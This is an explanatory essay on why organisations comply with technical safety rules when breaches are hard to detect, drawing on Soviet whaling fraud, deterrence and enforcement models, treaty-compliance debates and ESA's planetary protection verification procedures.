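# Compliance with technical safety rules when breaches are hard to see

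## What does it mean to comply with a safety rule when breaches are hard to see?

A technical safety rule sets out how an organisation must build, test, handle or contain something so that it does no serious harm. Examples include fire codes and limits on what a chemical plant may put into a river. Outsiders can easily check compliance with many of these rules. An inspector can walk through the building, and a neighbour may notice dead fish. Other rules govern work that few outsiders can check. The UK Space Agency's *UK launches planetary protection technical framework* (2025) describes one example, the planetary protection rules for space missions. They guard against forward contamination, in which a spacecraft carries unwanted material from Earth to another world, and backward contamination, in which a mission brings back something that could harm Earth. For the European ExoMars mission,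 technicians prepared a parachute for heating to 125°C in a special oven. Nobody can swab a lander once it has left for Mars, so everyone else depends on the records of the people who ran the oven.

Sterilising a lander is a low-visibility activity, meaning that outsiders cannot easily see whether the work follows the rules. It is hard to find out whether and why organisations follow the rules for such work, because the secrecy or distance that makes a breach tempting also hides the evidence.

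### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the motive, so a breach can be accidental or deliberate. A technician who misreads the oven's thermometer and a manager who orders the oven left off have both committed a breach. However, *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) starts from a 1979 definition by the political scientist Oran Young that counts only significant departures from the prescribed behaviour as violations.

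Implementation means putting a rule into law or procedure, such as a statute, a licence or a laboratory manual. Effectiveness is how much the rule reduces harm. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses a more modest measure of effectiveness, the desired change in behaviour, because many other things also affect harm.

Almost any combination of these three is possible. Raustiala observes that when the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, pollution fell so far that the new states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to implement. Conversely, Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal limits on smog, yet the number of days on which it exceeded them fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala attributes part of this decline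 to the law, though he allows that other factors may have helped.

Raustiala's main example of high compliance with little effect is whaling. The International Whaling Commission, set up by a 1946 convention, fixed a yearly limit on the catch. For most of the commission's history, he argues, the limit roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so whalers complied almost perfectly and the limit changed almost nothing. In treaty research, such a rule is said to have little depth, meaning that it required hardly any change from what whalers would have done without it. There is good evidence that the limits were lax. In 1958 the commission's scientists suggested an Antarctic limit of 10,000 "blue whale units", a common measure for whales of different species, but the actual limit was 15,000.

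But the near-perfect compliance was partly an illusion, as Raustiala concedes in a footnote. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales in the twentieth century and left 178,726 of them, a third, out of their reports to the commission. So one of the largest whaling nations wanted to catch far more whales than the limit allowed, and it ignored the limit. A stricter rule is the remedy when whalers obey a lax one, but if a major whaling nation is falsifying its returns, a stricter rule will produce more falsification unless somebody also checks the ships.

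Even an accurate compliance record can make a rule look more effective than it is. States choose which treaties to ratify, and those that join may be the ones that already intended to behave as the treaty requires. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) treats this as a serious problem for nearly all research on treaty compliance.

### Why breaches stay out of sight

The simplest reason a breach is hard to see is that the work happens somewhere closed or remote. Soviet factory ships operated in the Antarctic, thousands of miles from anyone with a reason to object. The inspectors on board were also Soviet, and *Soviet illegal whaling* (2011) reports that they worked mainly to help the fleets meet their production targets and routinely ignored illegal catches. A laboratory in the middle of a city can be just as closed. In such cases the breach may be obvious to anyone who gets inside,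 so access solves much of the problem.

Access helps less when the harm is rare or slow to arrive. A laboratory worker can skip a precaution a hundred times without catching anything, and each uneventful day looks like evidence that the precaution was unnecessary. In such cases, the person who breaks the rule may know as little about the danger as the regulator does. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, and its Office of the Inspector General raised concerns in *NRC OIG Releases Two Reports* that counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect parts are present in most, if not all, of them. The office could not establish how many such parts there are, because plants don't have to track them unless the matter becomes a significant threat to quality. A substandard valve can sit in a working plant for years if only an emergency would test it.

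In other cases, people can see the harm but not who caused it. Satellites detected 7,731 possible oil spills in European seas in 2022 and 2023, according to *EU Auditors find the Union is not doing enough to prevent pollution*, published by IAPH, the international association of ports. National authorities followed up less than half of them and confirmed pollution in 7% of cases, partly because they checked too long after the satellite image was taken. We can't tell from these figures how many of the unconfirmed alerts were real spills, because a slick that has dispersed looks the same as a false alarm by the time someone arrives. The audit that produced the figures, the European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025), also judged checks and inspections of ships insufficient.

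This last kind of invisibility helps explain why safety rules exist. A society can control dangerous work by letting victims sue afterwards or by prescribing precautions in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance that whoever did the harm will never be sued as one of four considerations that bear on the choice. We would therefore expect safety rules where harm is hard to trace. But they improve on lawsuits there only if someone can check the precaution itself, without waiting for harm to occur.

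Vague drafting also makes breaches harder to identify. Simmons's 1998 review notes that agreements often leave room for several interpretations and that governments are often ambiguous on purpose. An inspector may therefore see exactly what happened and still be unable to call it a breach.

### Known breaches and actual breaches

The detection probability is the chance that a given breach is found and traced to whoever committed it. The number of known breaches is then, on average,

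known breaches = number of actors × breach rate × detection probability,

if each actor in breach commits one. Take 1,000 laboratories. If 2% of them break a rule and the regulator catches half of those, it will know of 10 cases. If 20% break the rule and the regulator catches one in twenty, it will also know of 10 cases. The first regulator is missing 10 breaches and the second is missing 190, and nothing in the count itself tells them which position they are in.

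A clean record is weak evidence too. If 20 of the 1,000 laboratories are in breach and each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, there is about a 36% chance that the regulator finds none of them. A clean record is much weaker evidence when there are few actors. If only ten organisations in the world do some kind of work and two of them are in breach, with the same chance of discovery, there is about a 90% chance that neither is found.

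Trends in known breaches can also mislead. Suppose 200 of a regulator's 1,000 laboratories keep breaking a rule. If the regulator raises its detection probability from 5% to 10%, known cases rise from 10 to 20, and compliance appears to have worsened even though it hasn't changed. Something similar seems to happen in nuclear power, where operators must report certain safety events themselves. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers comply better with their reporting duties but had no effect on the care they took over safety. A closely monitored plant may therefore report more events without having more of them.

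It can also be unclear what denominator to use for a compliance rate. A rule against dumping oil applies every minute that a ship is at sea, and nobody can say how many separate opportunities to comply that makes. Simmons noted in 1998 that researchers looking at the same conduct disagree vehemently over how far international law governs it, partly because they lack an agreed denominator.

False records do further damage when regulators act on them, because they can lead regulators to change a rule in the wrong direction. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that males were under too much pressure, and it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to take the smaller females instead. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that the females were the ones already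 severely depleted.

### Evidence that can correct the count

The most direct remedy is to inspect sites at random. Regulators usually inspect where they expect trouble, so their findings don't represent all sites. If they choose sites at random, the share in breach among those they visit estimates the share everywhere, though the estimate will be too low if inspectors miss breaches. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this problem using data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. He used statistical models that accounted for missed violations and for violations that persisted between visits to study how detection rates varied between inspectors. If two people inspect similar plants and one regularly finds twice as many violations, the other is probably missing at least half.

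Independent measurements make it possible to check compliance without relying on the regulated party's own account. Satellite images of oil can do this, and so can physical regularities such as the usual sizes of whales. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko compared the lengths of sperm whales that Japan reported catching in the Southern Hemisphere with the true measurements from a Soviet fleet between 1960 and 1975. Before international observers arrived in 1972, the Soviet ships had killed 5,536 females, of which only 153, or 2.8%, were of legal size. The comparison suggested that the Japanese figures were falsified, though it depends on the two fleets having hunted comparable whales.

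Insiders often know about breaches that instruments cannot measure. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended on a wide range of groups, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on the obvious watchdogs, such as auditors and the securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a monetary reward. The sample includes only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many insiders kept quiet.

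Soviet whalers and biologists kept quiet about illegal catches for decades, under a law that made disclosure a crime. The truth emerged in the 1990s, and Clapham explains that it could emerge in such detail because the industry had secretly kept careful records of its real catches. According to one internal report from 1961, 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch violated the rules. Archives like these are about the best evidence there is of an actual breach rate, but they become available far too late to protect anything, and they exist only where the organisation that broke the rule kept accurate records for its own use.

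### Conditions that might secure compliance

Five conditions recur in explanations of why actors follow rules: breaches are likely to be detected, the penalty matters to the actors, there are few actors, the rule serves their own interests, and the costs are clear. Each is plausible but needs testing.

The most familiar condition for compliance is that breaches are likely to be detected. A second is that the penalty matters, because detection deters nobody if nothing follows. Enforcement against oil pollution in European waters appears to meet neither condition. The EU's auditors found that ships that discharge illegally rarely face effective or dissuasive penalties and that prosecutions are rare. Penalties can also take forms other than fines. Simmons's 2010 review emphasises reputation and the loss of future cooperation, but notes that reputation may have less effect where behaviour is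 difficult to observe.

Having only a small number of actors should help compliance, because each can watch the others and expects to deal with them again. Whaling is an early example of why relying on this is risky. In the 1961–62 season, five countries ran all 21 whaling fleets in the Antarctic. Many people at the International Whaling Commission knew that the Soviet Union was cheating, though probably not how much, but no government formally objected.

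Self-interest in the rule is the easiest condition to misunderstand. Political scientists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party gains more by continuing it than by ending it. Every whaling nation stood to gain if there were still whales to catch in twenty years, but each also stood to gain by catching more than its share while the others held back. An actor whose breach stays hidden can break the agreement and still enjoy its benefits. When breaches are hard to see, self-interest in the rule therefore has to mean that the actor would want to take the precaution even if nobody else ever learned of it.

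Finally, there are clear costs, which can mean two things. The cost of obeying the rule may be known and bounded. A space agency, for example, can work out what the oven, the clean room and the extra months will cost and budget for them. Or the cost of a breach may be plain to whoever commits it, as it is to a researcher who handles a lethal virus and knows that she would be the first to fall ill. Unlike a fine, this second kind of cost falls on the offender whether or not anyone detects the breach. A rule can have one kind of clear cost without the other. A tanker captain may know exactly what it costs to deliver oily waste to a port, and also know that pumping it overboard at night will cost him nothing, in which case knowing the cost of obeying only shows him how much he would save by cheating.

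Several fields have records long enough to test these conditions. Planetary protection rules bind a small group of space agencies and companies that no international body can punish. Laboratory biosafety, the rules and equipment that keep dangerous organisms from infecting staff or escaping, covers many laboratories, whose own workers are usually the first at risk. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agreements on the ozone layer restrict the production and trade of the chemicals that destroy it. Rules for oil tankers limit what they may discharge and specify the equipment they must carry. Industrial pollution law relies heavily on factories' own reports. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The newest case is advanced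 AI. A few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, work partly under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. These published policies set out which dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they do if they find them.

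## Why would anyone follow a rule that is rarely enforced?

The most familiar answer is deterrence: people keep a rule when breaking it would cost them more than it saves. Economists usually trace the argument to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh gains against risks like anyone else. Let c be the cost that an actor saves by a breach, p the detection probability, F the penalty, and s the loss that the actor can expect from the breach itself, whether or not anyone finds out. An actor who cares only about average costs complies if

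c ≤ pF + s.

Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, gives the simpler version without s.

Suppose a laboratory saves 1 by leaving out a precaution, and the penalty is 5. If the breach does the laboratory itself no harm, the detection probability p must reach 20% to deter it, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Now suppose the breach also costs the laboratory an average of s = 0.8, because its own staff sometimes fall ill. The expected penalty then only has to make up the remaining 0.2, so a detection probability of 4% is enough. If s rose to 1, the laboratory would take the precaution even with no inspectors.

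So s matters a great deal when breaches are hard to see, but it covers only the actor's own losses. If an escaped virus would cause losses of 0.8 to the laboratory and 500 to the surrounding city, the inequality leaves out the 500. The decision also depends on what the actor believes s to be, and a technician who has never fallen ill will probably put it close to zero, whatever the true figure is. The manager who saves the money may also never go near the virus.

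Regulators can replace inspections with higher fines only up to a point, because legislatures cap fines and no company can pay more than it owns. With s at zero, only the product of p and F matters in the inequality, so in theory a regulator could save money by dismissing most of its inspectors and raising fines to match. Some economists have argued for roughly this. With a fine of 500, catching one breach in 500 would deter the laboratory.

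### More compliance than the fines predict

Deterrence alone does not explain why firms comply with many environmental rules. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) describes this puzzle in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violators it finds, and those it does pursue can expect penalties well below the cost of complying. Yet firms comply a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

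His explanation was that firms deal with the same regulator year after year, and the regulator can keep track of which ones have broken the rules. It sorts firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the trusted group, but moves any firm it catches there into a watched group, which it inspects much more often. A watched firm can return to the trusted group only after an inspector has found it complying.

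An example with invented numbers shows why rare enforcement can work. Complying costs a firm 1 per period, and the largest fine the law allows is 5. The regulator inspects trusted firms 2% of the time. If it catches one breaking the rule, it imposes no fine but moves the firm to the watched group. It inspects watched firms 12% of the time and fines offenders 5. When it finds a watched firm complying, it returns the firm to the trusted group one time in six, so a watched firm that complies has a 2% chance per period of leaving the watched group.

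A watched firm that looks only one period ahead will break the rule, because the expected fine is 0.6 and complying costs 1. Over the long run, however, a firm that never complies will end up in the watched group for good and pay an average of 0.6 per period. A firm that complies while watched and cheats while trusted will spend half its time in each group, so it pays 1 half the time, or 0.5 per period. The second policy is cheaper, so a firm that considers the long run complies half the time. The regulator achieves this with an average inspection rate of only 7%. If it had inspected every firm at that rate, the expected fine would have been 0.35, and no firm with these costs would have complied.

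The model explains why a regulator lets off many of the violators it finds, since a first offence leads only to closer watching. In this example, every firm in the trusted group is breaking the rule despite its good record, and the watched firms comply for the chance to go back to breaking it.

The result is also fragile. A firm that discounted each later period by 2% would pay the fines and stay in the watched group. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, likewise finds that cooperation between firms and regulators depends on firms caring enough about future encounters to forgo the short-term gains from evasion. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington assumed identical firms whose costs the regulator knows, and shows that his results need not hold without those assumptions. In the example,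 if complying costs a firm 1.3, it will never comply, because alternating would cost it 0.65 per period and the fines cost only 0.6. If complying costs 0.3, the firm would always have complied under uniform inspection at 7%, but it cheats half the time under the two-group scheme.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), participants moved between two inspection groups with different inspection probabilities and fines. Their compliance shifted less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model in which people make calculation mistakes explained the difference.

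There may also be less to explain than economists first thought. In Norway, the authorities inspect firms less than once a year and seldom fine those they catch, yet serious violations of environmental rules seem fairly rare. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, separated minor violations from serious ones in the Norwegian enforcement data. The authorities were lax about minor violations, and firms committed plenty of them. Serious violations were less common, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. Both findings fit ordinary deterrence. The data had seemed paradoxical because averaging over all violations combined the low fines for trivial offences with the good compliance on serious ones. In the 2004 version, *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle allowed that the result may apply only to Norway.

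Official compliance rates may also overstate how many firms comply, as Heyes points out, and self-reporting makes this more likely. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* describes a small field experiment in Norway that randomly assigned firms to different kinds of scrutiny. Inspectors who visited sites found more violations than firms admitted in self-audits. Some of the "excess" compliance that puzzled economists was therefore probably unrecorded breaches. This matters even more for activities that are hard to observe, because the regulator in Harrington's model has to catch offenders before it knows whom to watch.

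### Help or punishment for states that break treaties

Governments that break treaties seldom face anything like a fine, so deterrence looks like an even weaker explanation for why they comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states nevertheless generally tend to keep their treaties. Officials lack the time to keep weighing the pros and cons of every commitment, so they follow the established rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so if many of them keep breaking one, it probably did not reflect those interests well enough. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this tendency from data. They adopt it as a working assumption, and they treat the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests, as an assumption too.

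Chayes and Chayes argue that calculated breaches are uncommon and that most apparent breaches have one of three causes. One is ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted the testing of components for such systems. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against an intricate set of secret internal rules. The unit satisfied itself that the items tested could not work as components, usually because of power limits or other design features that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes think that the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

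Another cause is lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The third cause is time. A government that agrees to cut pollution has to pass laws, and factories then have to change their equipment, so an early count will include many expected failures.

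None of these causes calls for punishment. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They and like-minded scholars, whom critics call the managerial school, recommend better ways to settle disputes, money and technical advice for states that need it, and more transparency about what each state is doing. They also see no need for perfect compliance. A treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, they argue, just as highway speed limits do in America, where police tolerate average speeds perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit. This view is reasonable where harm builds up gradually over many breaches, but it is a poor guide to rules for a lethal pathogen, where a single breach might cause a disaster.

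Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high and enforcement is rare, but deny that high compliance shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

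Deeper treaties, meaning those that require more change, are likely to need stronger enforcement. In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement, and each can punish the other's cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. The threat of high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but even the threat of high tariffs for ever cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so beyond some point no available punishment is large enough to prevent cheating.

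Their examples suggest that many well-kept treaties were shallow. SALT II, a Cold War agreement on strategic weapons, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They argue that even under the Montreal Protocol, most emissions cuts came before ratification. They concede that some arms treaties from the late Cold War and just after it were deep and had no provisions for punishment, but they discount these because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons no longer exists. That explanation fits the later treaties better than the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

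They also dispute that breaches are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, was ambitious, and the parties broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan announced. They quote the historian Robert Kaufman, who writes that Japan broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely" and argues that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Vague wording and a shortage of competent officials don't explain why Japan understated the size of its own ships.

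Both sides of this dispute assume that recorded compliance is high, which is a much less safe assumption when breaches are hard to see. Chayes and Chayes cite the whaling nations as states that complied fully with limits that were too lax, but the falsified Soviet returns undermine that example. A treaty can have a good compliance record because it requires little of its members or because nobody checks their returns.

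### A correlation between depth and enforcement

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried to measure the connection between depth and enforcement directly. He could not just count punishments, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, so he and two colleagues read the texts of 50 multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Another five had wording too vague to classify, such as a promise of "appropriate action". The other ten referred to specific sanctions, a procedure for imposing them, fines or enforcement in domestic law.

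The researchers then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In this sample, agreements that brought about larger changes in behaviour also tended to have stronger enforcement provisions.

This striking figure supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to. Downs calls the measure of depth "admittedly crude". It compares behaviour when states signed an agreement with later published accounts of the agreement's effects, so it can include changes that would have happened anyway, like the fall in pollution when the Soviet economies collapsed. It also measures what agreements achieved rather than what they required. If enforcement improves compliance, an enforced agreement will look deeper than an equally demanding one without enforcement. That difference would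 reflect the benefit of enforcement, but it would not show that states attach sanctions to demanding agreements in advance. Only ten of the agreements specify sanctions, so a few misjudged scores could change the result considerably.

Even a perfect measure would mainly show what governments believe, since they might attach penalties to demanding treaties in the mistaken belief that penalties help. As Downs acknowledges, the proper test would compare compliance across many deep agreements that differ only in whether anyone enforces them, but too few deep agreements without enforcement exist. Some cases do fit his view. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued ambitious but weakly enforced agreements, which suffered from the compliance problems he would expect.

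Chayes and Chayes set out the managerial school's answer to the charge of shallowness before Downs and his colleagues made the charge. A treaty can require little at first and more later, once its members have learned to work together. The ozone agreements followed this path. A 1985 convention contained no substantive obligations, the 1987 protocol required a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by the same date. Downs attributes part of this success to American chemical companies, which had developed substitutes and so had a strong incentive to lobby for the treaty. On that reading, the treaty's requirements became stricter because compliance had become cheap.

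He also compared 14 agreements in his sample that began with soft commitments and wide membership to seven that began with fewer states and had much stronger enforcement. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the stricter ones had since grown by 308% on average, so their sanctions had not deterred states from joining. But an agreement with few members can quadruple its membership more easily than one that most states have already joined, and seven agreements are a small sample.

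The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Downs grants that most agreements need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best way to handle difficulties that arise under them. Crossen (2003) reviews the dispute in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* and concludes that states comply mainly because environmental treaties require so little of them. She wants more demanding obligations with stronger enforcement, but warns that penalties will work only if states accept them as legitimate.

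Both approaches also depend on somebody noticing the breach, because a regulator can neither help nor punish a laboratory whose difficulties it does not know about. Once a breach is discovered, the hard part is deciding whether it was innocent. Downs observes that a state may claim a rule is ambiguous to excuse a deliberate breach, and that lack of capacity is partly a choice, because governments decide how much to spend on oversight. His argument suggests a rough test. An actor that was honestly confused should be keen to clarify the rule once someone points out the problem, whereas one that was exploiting the confusion will resist. Concealment is stronger evidence of a deliberate breach, because an organisation that keeps a false set of records alongside a true one understands the rule.

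### Telling norms and reputation from fear

Many people who do dangerous work also follow rules because they see it as part of doing the job properly. A professional norm is a standard that members of a profession accept as a guide to their own conduct and as grounds for criticising each other. In a study of paper mills, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have used social norms and corporate culture to explain why firms comply more than the penalties seem to warrant.

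In the deterrence inequality, a norm adds to s, the term that applies whether or not anyone detects the breach. An engineer who would be ashamed to sign off an untested valve would feel that shame even if nobody else ever learned of it. A loss of reputation works more like a penalty, since it happens only if other people find out. Colleagues can often see much of the work that the public can't, so concern for their opinion may encourage compliance more than concern for the public's.

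Much of the evidence that norms lead people to comply is equally consistent with fear of punishment. Chayes and Chayes regard the care with which governments negotiate treaties as the strongest circumstantial evidence that they feel bound by them. A government that worried only about retaliation would negotiate just as carefully. Researchers have also interviewed firms about their motives, but a manager who complies out of fear has every reason to claim to act on principle. Fear may even lead a firm to do more than a rule requires, because a margin protects it from being penalised by mistake when inspectors' measurements are imprecise.

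A better approach is to change one motive and leave the others alone. If fear of penalties drives compliance, a believable increase in the chance of detection should raise it, while people who already comply out of conviction should not change their behaviour. Telle's Norwegian experiment comes close to this test. Announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, which counts against simple deterrence, unless the firms did not believe the announcement or did not expect penalties to follow. But auditing a firm made it comply substantially better afterwards. The visit may have frightened the firm, or it may have taught managers what the rule required, as the managerial school would expect. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending some firms an adviser with no power to report them and others an inspector who offers no advice. Firms also under-reported their own violations,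 which suggests that any norm of honesty was too weak to make them report fully to the regulator.

Nyborg and Telle's finding about minor and serious violations does not show whether managers comply out of fear or conscience, because either motive could produce it. The authorities threaten harsh punishment for the same violations that a decent plant manager would most want to avoid. We would learn more from cases where the penalty does not match the danger, such as a dangerous breach that carries no penalty or a harmless one that carries a heavy fine.

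To test whether reputation motivates compliance, a regulator could inspect two sets of plants equally often and impose the same fines, but publish its findings for only one set. Better compliance in that set would suggest that reputation matters, though managers might have improved only what the published findings cover, much as happened with local monitoring in Bizet's study of nuclear plants.

The strongest evidence for a norm is good conduct by people who were sure that nobody would ever check. The Soviet whaling fleets showed no such conduct. A fair test also needs a rule that is burdensome to follow, because a scientist may follow a precaution out of pride when it takes an afternoon but drop it when it would delay her project by two years. The most informative cases are therefore burdensome rules that nobody has the power to enforce, in fields where independent records show what people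 did.

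## How do planetary protection rules secure compliance without an enforcer?

Planetary protection is close to a test of whether agencies follow rules out of conscience or fear of punishment. Cleaning a Mars lander takes years of work, and no international body can stop an agency from launching a dirty one or fine it for doing so. The test is imperfect because most of the evidence about how clean the landers were comes from the agencies that built them.

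### From a treaty to a project requirement

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the only part of the system that binds states under international law. The technical rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. According to COSPAR (2025), 114 nations have ratified the treaty.

Article IX of the treaty requires states exploring space to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. Article VI makes each state responsible for everything its nationals do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise private missions. The treaty does not define harmful contamination or set requirements for particular missions.

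COSPAR's policy sets out the detailed rules. The latest version, COSPAR (2026), which the organisation's leadership approved in November 2025, describes itself as a voluntary standard with no legal force. States can meet their treaty duties without using COSPAR, according to *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. In practice, states have relied on COSPAR for five decades.

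COSPAR's guidelines are voluntary for governments, but once a space agency adopts them, they become compulsory for the people working on its missions, including the technicians who take swabs. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) describes how this works at the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA's policy obliges its missions to follow the guidelines, a European engineering standard turns them into 80 requirements, and each project tailors those requirements to its spacecraft. A planetary protection lead within the project passes the relevant requirements on to subcontractors and instrument suppliers.

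### The categories and the spore limits

How strict the requirements are depends on where a spacecraft is going and whether it will touch anything. COSPAR sorts missions into five categories.

| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as certain asteroids | None |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where the chance of harmful contamination is remote, such as Venus or the Moon | Documents, and for some lunar missions a list of organic materials |
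| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and of icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa | A flight path that avoids accidental impact, cleanroom assembly |
| IV | Landers and probes on the same bodies | Limits on microbes, partial sterilisation, laboratory tests |
| V | Missions that return to Earth | For "restricted" returns, such as those from Mars, sterilising or sealing in whatever comes back |

A mission is assigned the strictest category that applies to any part of its route. If a spacecraft bound for an asteroid of little scientific interest swings past Mars to gain speed, it belongs in Category III. Under the 2026 version, missions to icy worlds start in the stricter categories, and a team that wants the more lenient Category II must now justify it.

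Category IVa, one of three subcategories for Mars landers, covers those without instruments for detecting living organisms. Each may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its exposed surfaces at launch, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) lists the Curiosity rover and the InSight lander among the missions under this rule. The density limit is the stricter of the two for landers with less than 1,000 square metres of exposed surface, counting internal surfaces. A lander with 200 square metres would reach it at 60,000 spores.

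Category IVb covers landers that look for life. They must meet the same limits, and the team must also either reduce the whole lander to 30 spores or sterilise the parts that handle samples and keep them from being contaminated again. Category IVc sets similar requirements for missions to "special regions", places on Mars where microbes from Earth might be able to multiply.

COSPAR defines a spore more narrowly than a biologist would, counting only microbes that survive 15 minutes at 80°C and then grow on a particular nutrient plate within 72 hours at 32°C. Engineers on the Viking missions of the 1970s chose this test because spores are unusually hardy, so a treatment that kills them should kill most other things. But the count leaves out any microbe that the heat kills or that will not grow on the plate. A lander with 300,000 countable spores may carry many more live microbes, so an agency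 can comply fully without anyone knowing exactly how much life it has sent to Mars. ESA's *Modernizing planetary protection toolkits* (2025) calls the current standards outdated because they rest on the Viking methods.

### How ESA checks a Mars rover

ESA's rover *Rosalind Franklin*, which has yet to launch, is designed to search for life at a site called Oxia Planum. The *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) describes the procedure the rover has to pass through. ESA published the handbook in July 2026 because project teams had the 80 requirements but no information on why they existed or how to verify them.

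The project team first proposes a category. For *Rosalind Franklin*, the team studied the landing site, including maps of gullies and dark streaks on slopes that might be signs of water. If the rover could reach a special region, it would belong in Category IVc. ESA's planetary protection officer, who works outside the project, reviews the proposal and can consult COSPAR's panel of experts. For a Mars lander, the officer and the heads of ESA's safety office and quality department must all approve the category.

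The team then writes a plan for meeting the limits. For ExoMars 2016, an earlier mission that carried an orbiter and a test lander called *Schiaparelli*, engineers drew up a spore budget and a testing plan for each item of the spacecraft. As with a weight budget, a part that uses more than its share leaves less for the rest.

Spacecraft assembly takes place in cleanrooms with filtered air. People account for over 70% of the contamination there, so they pass through an air shower and work in protective suits. To kill microbes, engineers also bake components that can withstand the heat.

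To test a surface, a technician rubs it with a swab or wipe and notes the location and the operator's name on a record sheet. A laboratory then heats the sample, cultures it and counts the colonies. ESA carried out 3,236 of these assays for ExoMars 2016 and about 12,205 for *Rosalind Franklin* and the module that carries it to Mars, according to *Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026), a study of what planetary protection costs the agency. The work on the rover has occupied around nine planetary protection engineers and five laboratory technicians.

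Some limits are too low to verify by counting colonies alone. The limit for the rover's "ultraclean zone", which protects the samples, is 0.03 spores per square metre, or about one spore for every 33 square metres, so finding none on a small swabbed area would be weak evidence that the zone met it. For limits this low, COSPAR's method is to count the spores before sterilisation and then apply the known effect of the treatment. If a lander starts with 300,000 spores and the treatment kills all but one in 10,000, about 30 remain. The evidence is then largely the swab count from before treatment and proof that the oven held the right temperature for long enough.

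The handbook makes the planetary protection officer responsible for independent assays on the spacecraft and in its cleanrooms, especially just before engineers close up the hardware for the last time, so the officer does not have to rely only on the project's results. The team also submits a pre-launch report, which the same three officials must approve. Further reports follow after launch and at the end of the mission, which is too late to catch a falsified result or a recontaminated panel.

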